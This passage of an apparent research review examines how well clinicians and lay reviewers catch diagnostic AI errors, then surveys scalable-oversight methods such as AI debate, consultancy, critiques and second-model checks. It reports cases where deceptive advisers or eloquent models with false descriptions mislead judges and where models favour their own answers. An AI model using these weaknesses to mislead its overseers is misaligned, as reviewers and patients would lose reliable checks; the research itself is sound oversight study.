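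## Experiments comparing clinicians with more and less training

If medical training helps people tell an AI's wrong diagnoses from its right ones, clinics have a good reason to require trained reviewers. Xu and colleagues tested this in a second study, in which physicians and medical students diagnosed skin diseases with an AI's help.

### Physicians naming skin diseases

The researchers recruited 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, and 320 medical students. Each participant saw 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. A photograph could show any of 34 conditions, so the task was much harder than telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The researchers chose the photographs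 so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time.

Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases on their own and in 33% with the AI's help. Wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. In the mole experiment, wrong diagnoses had lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points. The medical students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more than they did, whether it was right or wrong.

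Orson Xu told MIT that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the same explanation to form an opinion. The results for the different explanations fit this account. Physicians gained most from a verdict without reasons (26 points) and least from the language model's reasons (18 points), although this difference was not statistically significant. The order was reversed among lay people. The language model's reasons did make physicians better at knowing when they were right, which would help them decide which cases to refer. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with those reasons and 0.08 without any AI.

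### How much the wrong advice could spoil

A physician who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy to bad advice, while the lay participants, who started near 70%, could lose about six times as much.

Accuracy also misses some of the influence of wrong advice. Suppose a physician types "eczema" for a case of Lyme disease, then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea. The AI has changed the physician's mind, but both answers are wrong, so the score stays the same. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the physicians rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses.

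The comparison with students is better evidence because both groups did the same task. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential people, meaning those who were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong, was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But as in the mole experiment, a weak judge could count as deferential without following the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of being counted as deferential, and a student who knew less about skin disease would have an even higher chance. Some or all of the gap could therefore exist because physicians knew more, not because they were more resistant to the AI.

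The physicians' larger problem was rejecting good advice. They were right in 33% of cases overall, but probably in only zero to 11.5% of the cases that the AI got wrong. If so, they put the AI's diagnosis first in only 39% to 42% of the cases where it was right. The right diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of all cases, so they must often have listed the AI's suggestion lower down.

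The physicians had some excuse, because nobody had told them that the researchers had picked images on which the AI did well. In wider testing, the same model averaged 48% across the four main diseases and 14% across the other 30, so distrusting it would often have been justified. The physicians also had only a photograph, without the history and examination they would normally use. Still, if they resisted the AI's errors by discounting most of its suggestions, they had not learned to tell which ones were wrong.

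### Clinicians who followed bad advice

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AI misled medical experts too in earlier studies outside dermatology. In several of these experiments, the clinicians started out much more accurate, so their accuracy could fall further.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), an essay by a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes two of these experiments. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, they were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than when they worked alone. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss.

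The other experiment tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave the physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions.

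The 11.6-point gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the cases that contained them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. It also can't show how much the course helped, if at all, because there was no group without it.

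In one of the altered cases, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the case.

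Anyone who reads carefully can find that the case contains no electromyogram, although knowing what drooping eyelids and those antibodies point to takes medical training. A clinic assistant could catch errors of this kind by comparing every test an AI cites with the patient's record, but Qazi and colleagues did not test this with lay people.

### An AI that stopped working

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment that Schlicker and colleagues published in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI. The AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last block it was always wrong. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

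These figures give a rough idea of the physicians' catch rate. In the last block, physicians could be right only by overriding the AI, so they caught at least 58% of its errors. That is as high as the most generous estimate for the lay people who judged moles. Comparing heart sounds with moles is risky, but these physicians could evidently interpret some of the sounds for themselves.

In the first block, however, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. If they also caught 58% of its errors in that block, they must have rejected about 16% of its right answers. That would make them about 3.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to be 9 times as likely.

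Only 6 of the 48 physicians remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Judging whether an AI has become less accurate ought to require expertise in its field, yet most of these physicians failed to report a change from nearly always right to always wrong. Neely notes as limitations that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw in the last block. A slower decline would probably be even harder for one person to notice, though a hospital that tracks thousands of results could detect it.

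### Giving people of different experience the same task

The best way to measure the effect of experience is to give more and less experienced people the same cases and the same wrong advice. Researchers have long known that experienced clinicians can still accept wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of a system's wrong advice.

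Dratsch and colleagues directly compared radiologists at three levels of experience, in an experiment that a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the clearest estimate of automation bias. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

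Radiologists at all three experience levels gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, that share fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists were therefore more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to correct the AI's errors, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases.

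He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, varied training instead of years in practice. They taught medical novices to spot lung cancer on CT scans and then had them diagnose real patients' scans. Some novices saw an AI's assessments only while diagnosing, and others also saw them while learning. Both groups disagreed with the AI's wrong answers about two thirds of the time. Novices who saw the assessments only while diagnosing also disagreed with 23% of the AI's right answers, compared with 16% for those who also saw them while learning.

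The published figures allow an estimate of how much each group raised or lowered the accuracy of its AI's diagnoses. For the lung scans, they imply that the AI was right between 80% and 84% of the time.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after review | Accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, moles | 29–58% | 15–21% | 76% | 83% |
| Novices who saw the AI only while diagnosing, lung scans | 67% | 23% | 75% | 80–84% |
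| Novices who also learned with the AI, lung scans | 65% | 16% | 81% | 80–84% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 20% | 62% | 70% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 25% | 19% | 64% | 70% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 18% | 71% | 70% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were clearly more accurate than the suggestions they reviewed, by about one percentage point, and only because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong. If they had corrected wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones at the same rates with a system that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 80%. They might well have rejected fewer correct suggestions from a better system, but they would have had to reject very few to be more accurate than it was.

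The mammogram figures probably understate how often radiologists doubted a wrong suggestion, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong rating is counted as having missed the error. This matters for referral, where a reviewer who doubts a suggestion can pass the case on and doesn't have to give the right answer.

The novices reading lung scans did surprisingly well compared with the radiologists. Each scan needed a yes-or-no answer, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer from the AI was automatically right. The novices had also been trained in the exact task. Learning with the AI made them more willing to accept its right answers without making them less resistant to its wrong ones. It also changed which mistakes they made. Novices who saw the AI only while diagnosing raised fewer false alarms than novices without any AI, but found nine percentage points fewer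 of the cancers. Those who had also learned with it found about five points more.

In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about the same as for all participants. Incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point drop for all participants.

On this evidence, experience reduces the harm from wrong advice by perhaps half, so a hospital choosing between a novice and a veteran reviewer should choose the veteran. But the veteran's advantage is far too small to reach the 19-to-1 ratio needed to override a 95% accurate AI.

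### When the results are there to see

Tracking outcomes seemed to need little expertise. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice from outcomes alone that an AI was wrong. In their two experiments, the AI gave patients meaningless labels of high or low sensitivity to a drug, rather than diagnoses.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. For each patient, they saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

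The physicians' own choices made the error harder to notice. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30, which made the label seem accurate. Among patients who got the drug, the recovery rate was the same in both groups, but a physician could see this only by comparing the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

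The drug in the second experiment had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in lay people recruited online.

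The disease was invented, so medical knowledge could not help, and the physicians had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a dermatologist can spot a bad diagnosis of a mole, but they do suggest that medical training doesn't protect people from drawing the wrong conclusion from a series of results. The physicians had to judge from memory. Anyone, including a clinic assistant, who sorted the 60 patients by label, treatment and recovery in a spreadsheet would probably have seen that the label made no difference.

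### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The MIT researchers recommend a similar approach, as does a recent review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Bihorac cites. The idea is that people who have already thought about a case will notice when the AI's answer doesn't fit.

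So far, answering before seeing the AI's verdict has not made clinicians more accurate. In the skin study, physicians who answered first ended up no more accurate than those who saw the AI's verdict first. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not improve performance overall. In its last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Bihorac also describes a Stanford and Microsoft trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. They averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

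Answering before seeing the AI's verdict may have a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. In the skin study, the share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's verdict first with a language model's explanation than among those who answered first. But this measure has the same weakness described earlier.

The Stanford and Microsoft trial revealed a different danger, that the AI may repeat the physician's diagnoses. When the AI had seen a physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in 3%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, so the exact values are uncertain. But if the AI is repeating the physician's list, then on Goldman's analysis its agreement adds little or nothing. A physician who wants an independent opinion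 should write down an answer first and keep it from the AI.

Clinics could use those written answers even if they don't improve the final diagnosis. The answers record what the reviewer thought before the AI had any influence, so once the true diagnosis is known, the clinic can work out how often the reviewer and the AI were each right.

### Less experienced clinicians with AI, and experts without it

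Reviewers may not need to catch many errors if AI raises their overall accuracy enough. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how clinicians of different skill levels performed with and without an AI trained on more than four million skin images and image–text pairs.

In one experiment, 34 clinicians diagnosed lesions suspected of being cancer, using an ordinary photograph and a magnified one. Non-experts were right 45% of the time alone and 59% with the AI, while experts were right 55% of the time alone and 65% with it. The non-experts with AI did slightly better than the experts without it, although the uncertainty ranges for those two results overlap. Because the non-experts were still clinicians, the experiment doesn't show that a clinic assistant could do the same.

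The experts still did better when both groups had the AI, but their lead shrank from ten points to six. Experts also made better decisions about how to manage a lesion, even without the AI. Yan and colleagues scored how appropriate each decision was, and unaided experts scored 0.74 while non-experts with the AI scored 0.70. A clinician can get the correct diagnosis from the AI and still not know whether to cut the lesion out, freeze it or wait.

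General practitioners still often made potentially harmful management decisions when they had good advice from an AI. In another experiment, 30 of them assessed photographs covering 98 skin conditions. With the AI, they included the right diagnosis in their top three in 48% of cases, up from 27% without it. The share of their management decisions that were potentially harmful fell only from 40% to 34%.

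### Physicians who approve an AI's consultations

Reviewers in these experiments mostly received a verdict and a picture. Those in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) received much more information. The paper's system, Google's g-AMIE, interviews patients by text and asks follow-up questions to decide between possible diagnoses. A second AI program checks that each message doesn't give the patient individual medical advice. Afterwards, g-AMIE writes up the case, proposes diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

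A primary care physician then reviews everything on one screen, including the full transcript of the interview. The physician can edit any part of the write-up, approve the message, or decide that the patient needs a follow-up consultation, for example when unsure about the case. These reviewers had the medical knowledge to judge a case, with at least five years of experience, and had supervised other clinicians.

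The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios played by actors. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians took histories under the same restrictions as g-AMIE, and supervising physicians reviewed their work in the same way. Independent physicians judged the final decisions better when g-AMIE had taken the history. Reviewing its work also took less of a physician's time than a full consultation had in earlier research. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates the human clinicians, who don't normally work under these restrictions.

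Every interview went to a supervising physician, so the comparison shows who prepares the best cases for review but not how much the review added. One case in which the AI's write-up didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital suggests where a physician's knowledge would matter. A reviewer can check what the write-up says against the transcript, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission.

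### Clinicians with AI against the AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial comparing physicians who could use GPT-4, an older model, with physicians who had only their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Physicians gained little from having GPT-4 available, even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the physicians without it.

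In the more recent experiments, too, physicians using AI generally scored lower than the AI itself. In the skin study they scored 33%, while the AI was expected to score 79%. On heart sounds they scored 81% and the AI scored 90%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes this partly to clinicians' confidence in their first impressions, which leads them to dismiss accurate suggestions and accept wrong ones that match what they already thought.

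Some experts are still better than the AI. Yan and colleagues compared their system with 1,090 clinicians on skin cancer images. The system was right 71.7% of the time, while the clinicians averaged 66.3%. But clinicians with three to ten years of experience beat it by 1.4 percentage points, and those with more than ten years beat it by 1.9. Clinicians this close to the AI in accuracy can contribute a lot if they make mistakes on different cases than it does. But the next generation of models may erase leads this small.

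If experts no longer improve on the AI's accuracy, it matters much less whether an expert or a clinic assistant approves each diagnosis. Both would do better to leave the AI's answer in place and refer the cases they doubt. Experts would probably still be better at choosing those cases, because inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they rejected right ones.

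These experiments also kept experts from doing much of what they can do in practice. Participants had only a photograph, a recording or a written case, and the AI had usually seen the same evidence. In a clinic, a dermatologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can feel the mole, ask when it changed and order a biopsy. The results are a reason to stop asking experts to second-guess an AI from the same evidence, but we can learn little from them about how well experts resolve doubtful cases when they can gather new evidence.

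Experts would then review fewer but harder diagnoses. They could also audit random samples, as the legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes in *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Either way, hospitals would still need people who can diagnose without the AI, and those people would need opportunities to learn how.

Working with AI doesn't necessarily prevent novices from improving. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, novices who had AI help with their first 15 lung scans were 10 percentage points more accurate on the next 15, which they read alone, than novices who had never had it. The kind of help seems to matter. Bihorac describes a trial in China in which, a week after any AI tools were taken away, fourth-year medical students were given one difficult case to diagnose. Of those who had started with a tool that only asked them to explain their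 reasoning, 24.6% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for the answer from the start and 9% of those who had practised without AI.

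## Experiments on methods that help non-experts judge

Experience made reviewers better at catching an AI's errors, but not enough for them to overrule an accurate system. Another approach is to change what reviewers see so that they can make the remaining judgement with the skills they have. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

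Researchers hope that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two play on to the end, the novice only has to count the score. If two AI systems could similarly reduce a dispute about a diagnosis to something easy to check, a clinic assistant might be able to judge it.

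### One wrong diagnosis, presented five ways

Suppose the clinic's AI says that a mole on a 72-year-old woman's right forearm is harmless. It gives two reasons: the mole has not changed since an examination two years ago, and its pigment forms a regular network under magnification. The mole is actually a melanoma. The old examination was of a mole on her left arm, and the network is irregular, but the assistant doesn't know any of this.

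In consultancy, the assistant questions a single AI adviser that may be wrong. When the assistant asks how it knows that the mole has not changed, the AI quotes the measurement in the record, "5 mm". The assistant then has to think to ask which arm the doctor measured. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the assistant's position.

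In a debate, a second AI system with the same photograph and records argues that the mole is a melanoma, which gives the assistant the rival argument that Goldman's novice needed. Each system states its answer, they take turns arguing, and the assistant picks a winner. When the first system says that the mole hasn't changed, the second replies that the entry is about the left arm. The assistant opens the record and confirms this.

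With an AI-written critique, the second system looks for faults in the diagnosis but does not defend an opposing answer. It might point out that the diagnosis names the wrong arm, or report that it found no faults.

Decomposition splits the diagnosis into small claims that the assistant checks one at a time: the earlier entry concerns this mole, the mole was 5 mm wide then, it is 5 mm wide now, and the pigment network is regular. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an early version called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts that each take a manageable amount of time.

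Finally, the clinic can run the photograph through a second model that another company built from different images. If the second model classifies the photograph as melanoma, the assistant refers the patient without needing to understand why the two results differ.

Debate, critique and decomposition could each lead the assistant to the wrong arm, and none would teach the assistant to tell a regular pigment network from an irregular one.

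### Why a debate might favour the truth

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, an AI gives the number of primes below a million, which the judge can't count. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and an opposing AI identifies which one. The disputed half is then split the same way, and after about 20 splits the AIs disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up counts and test one number.

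In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can verify answers to problems in the class NP by checking a proposed solution. If both debaters play perfectly, debate lets the same judge answer problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and AI systems don't play perfectly.

"AI safety via debate" also states a condition that matters a great deal for diagnosis. The debaters must be able to show the judge evidence that can't be a lie. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In the paper's small test, two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image by revealing one pixel at a time to a machine judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

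### When the judge has not read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in every role. The 19 participants, who included 12 students from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

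Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, as the second AI did with the wrong arm. But when GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy: the judge was right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at choosing quotations and at deceiving the judge.

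Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI debaters' results by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges answered questions about a story they could not read in full. They scored 60% from the question alone, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate, which is close to the 89% scored in earlier tests by people who could read the whole story.

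Suppose the clinic assistant could judge debates about moles that well, and was right 88% of the time whether the clinic's AI was right or wrong. The assistant would reject 88% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and 12% of its right ones, a ratio of about 7. That ratio is still too low to justify overriding an AI that is right 95% of the time, because the assistant would be right less often than the AI. Referral would work well, though. Of 1,000 moles, the assistant would send 158 to the dermatologist, including 44 of the 50 that the AI got wrong, whereas a random audit of 158 would find about 8 of those errors.

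The real figure would probably be lower, since an AI tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. But if debates about moles worked roughly as well as debates about stories, lay oversight would be well worth having.

### Lay judges and scientific claims

Two later experiments used topics closer to medicine. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o acted either as the debaters or as a single adviser, and had reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

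Their results also show that people who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a lone adviser wrongly contradicted them. Across all sessions, people rejected the adviser's position 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right. This ratio of 2.3 is about the same as for the lay people who judged moles, although the subject and the AI were quite different.

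If one debater argued for the AI's diagnosis, debate judges who are right 70% of the time would catch 70% of wrong diagnoses and reject 30% of correct ones. The ratio is the same, but they would catch nearly twice as many errors. This is a real improvement, because the ratio usually falls when people simply become more suspicious.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser ended at about 50%.

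Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make these judges reliable. Their improvement was statistically significant, but they started below chance and ended not far above it. The percentages match 38 of 92 people at the start and 53 at the end, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | After a debate |
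|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of obscure science | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' votes, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A clinic with several assistants might therefore do better to have them vote separately and refer the moles they feel unsure about.

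### An adviser that is usually right

In all four experiments, the lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Diagnostic software would have to be more accurate than that for anyone to buy it. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will also be right 95% of the time, which is much harder to beat than the consultancy scores in the table.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used this tougher comparison, and their experiment is the closest of these to a lay review of medical answers. They paid 106 UK freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Participants read each answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and gave their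 final view. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guided group scored 73% and the others 74%, and neither group did better than it would have by simply believing GPT-4. Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than for correct answers. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. An expert could reasonably infer this, knowing where a contradiction should turn up, but a lay person may find nothing only because they searched in the wrong place.

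The guidance wasn't very good. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A current model could probably write better guidance. In an earlier pilot with an older model, 192 people answered four questions each. Those who chatted with the AI scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each side scored 73%. The AI alone scored 75%. One round of argument is a weak form of debate, so the pilot doesn't show that a full debate would fail.

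Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the most encouraging early result, which came from Bowman and colleagues' test of "sandwiching". In sandwiching, people who know less than the AI try to get reliable answers from it, and researchers then mark those answers against an expert standard. Bowman and colleagues imagined non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical text, but their experiment used 100 exam questions and 100 questions about long stories. People who chatted with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only five people did each task, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

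On the exam questions, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because people may also have sent more messages about harder questions. If they are right, the team beat the model because the people already knew some of the answers, not because they learned to spot its mistakes. A clinic assistant who used the same strategy but knew no dermatology would approve every diagnosis the model gave.

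### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in the story experiments could read but had not seen the story, so a genuine quotation gave them part of what they were missing. The clinic assistant already has the whole photograph of the mole but lacks the skill to interpret it, and no quotation supplies that skill.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges to compare gaps in information with gaps in ability. When the debaters had an article that the judge hadn't seen, the judge was usually more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, as in mathematics, debate helped a little or not at all. On questions with images that the judge could also see, the judge was not significantly more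 accurate with debate than when answering directly.

Judges given the hidden article did better than those who only saw a debate about it. For the mole on the forearm, this suggests that the software should show the old record next to the diagnosis, with the arm highlighted.

Kenton and colleagues also let a single AI adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real diagnostic AI would. The AI judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. A reviewer who judged this way would be no better than a random audit at choosing which cases to refer. When a second model argued against the adviser, the judges became much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

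Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own result. In their experiment, the debaters and judges differed only in access to the text, and without verified quotations a debater could have made up a different story. In a debate about a scan, a debater could likewise describe the image falsely. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which had models debate images in front of a machine judge that couldn't see them, warns that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge. The assistant, who can see the image, is slightly better off and would notice if a debater called a brown mole blue, but might not notice a false claim that the mole's pigment network is regular.

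*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots from a project meant to test judges with a real gap in skill. People who could not program judged what a piece of code would produce, with help from AI debaters or a single adviser. The team dropped the project, mainly because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about whether debate can make up for missing skill.

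Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested language-model judges on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate worked better than consultancy only when the judge's ability was above some threshold. This is encouraging for reviewers with partial training, such as a nurse who has spent a year in a skin clinic, but nobody has measured that threshold for people looking at moles.

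Medical versions of debate exist. In *BLUEmed* (2026), one AI agent draws on Mayo Clinic guidelines and another on the health website WebMD, and they argue about whether a doctor's note contains an error. A third model decides which agent won, so the results don't show whether a lay person could judge the debate.

### Critiques, small steps and second models

A critic has an advantage over a debater because it doesn't have to invent a case against a correct diagnosis. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes its critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. But a critique helps only if the reviewer acts on it. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises checking whether the judge uses the critique as a chance to verify or treats it as testimony. An assistant who reads "the record is about the left arm" can verify this by opening the record,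 but can only believe or disbelieve "the network looks irregular to me". *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which GPT-4 set out where it and the user disagreed and criticised both diagnoses, but the users were licensed physicians, who could check much more of what it wrote than a non-expert could.

Checking a diagnosis in small steps brings a different problem, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between a check that passes a false claim and a check that the person carries out wrongly. Suppose a diagnosis rests on five claims, and the assistant rejects a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 5% of the time. The assistant will reject at least one claim about 84% of the time if one is false, and 23% of the time if all five are true. A rejection is therefore less than 4 times as likely when the diagnosis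 contains a false claim as when it doesn't. If an opposing AI picks out the one claim it disputes and the assistant checks only that claim, the figures are 80% and 5%, a ratio of 16.

Those invented numbers illustrate why adding debate to decomposition works better than decomposition alone, assuming that the opposing AI finds the false claim and the assistant can check it. However, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports, from an experiment with a machine judge, that a few checks can be worse than none. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for supervising a model step by step comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where many steps have a definite right answer.

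Checking a diagnosis with a second model requires the least of the reviewer, who only has to notice when the two models disagree. But the second model must be able to catch errors, and some models catch very few. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate checking models with 6,853 judgements by physicians on whether a medical answer met a given standard. The physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so a model that always answered yes would agree with them that often without catching any errors. The larger freely available models came close to always answering yes, whereas GPT-5 was too strict and answered yes nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians.

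Independent checks are also hard to get. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and AI models ranked the same clinical answers. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists'. Asking a model to check its own answers, or those of a closely related model, may therefore add little. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used human raters as well as judging models from four companies, on the grounds that language models share errors and can agree on a wrong answer. These studies compare models with people, but don't measure whether a lay reviewer judges better when shown a second model's verdict.

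### Systems that learn to convince

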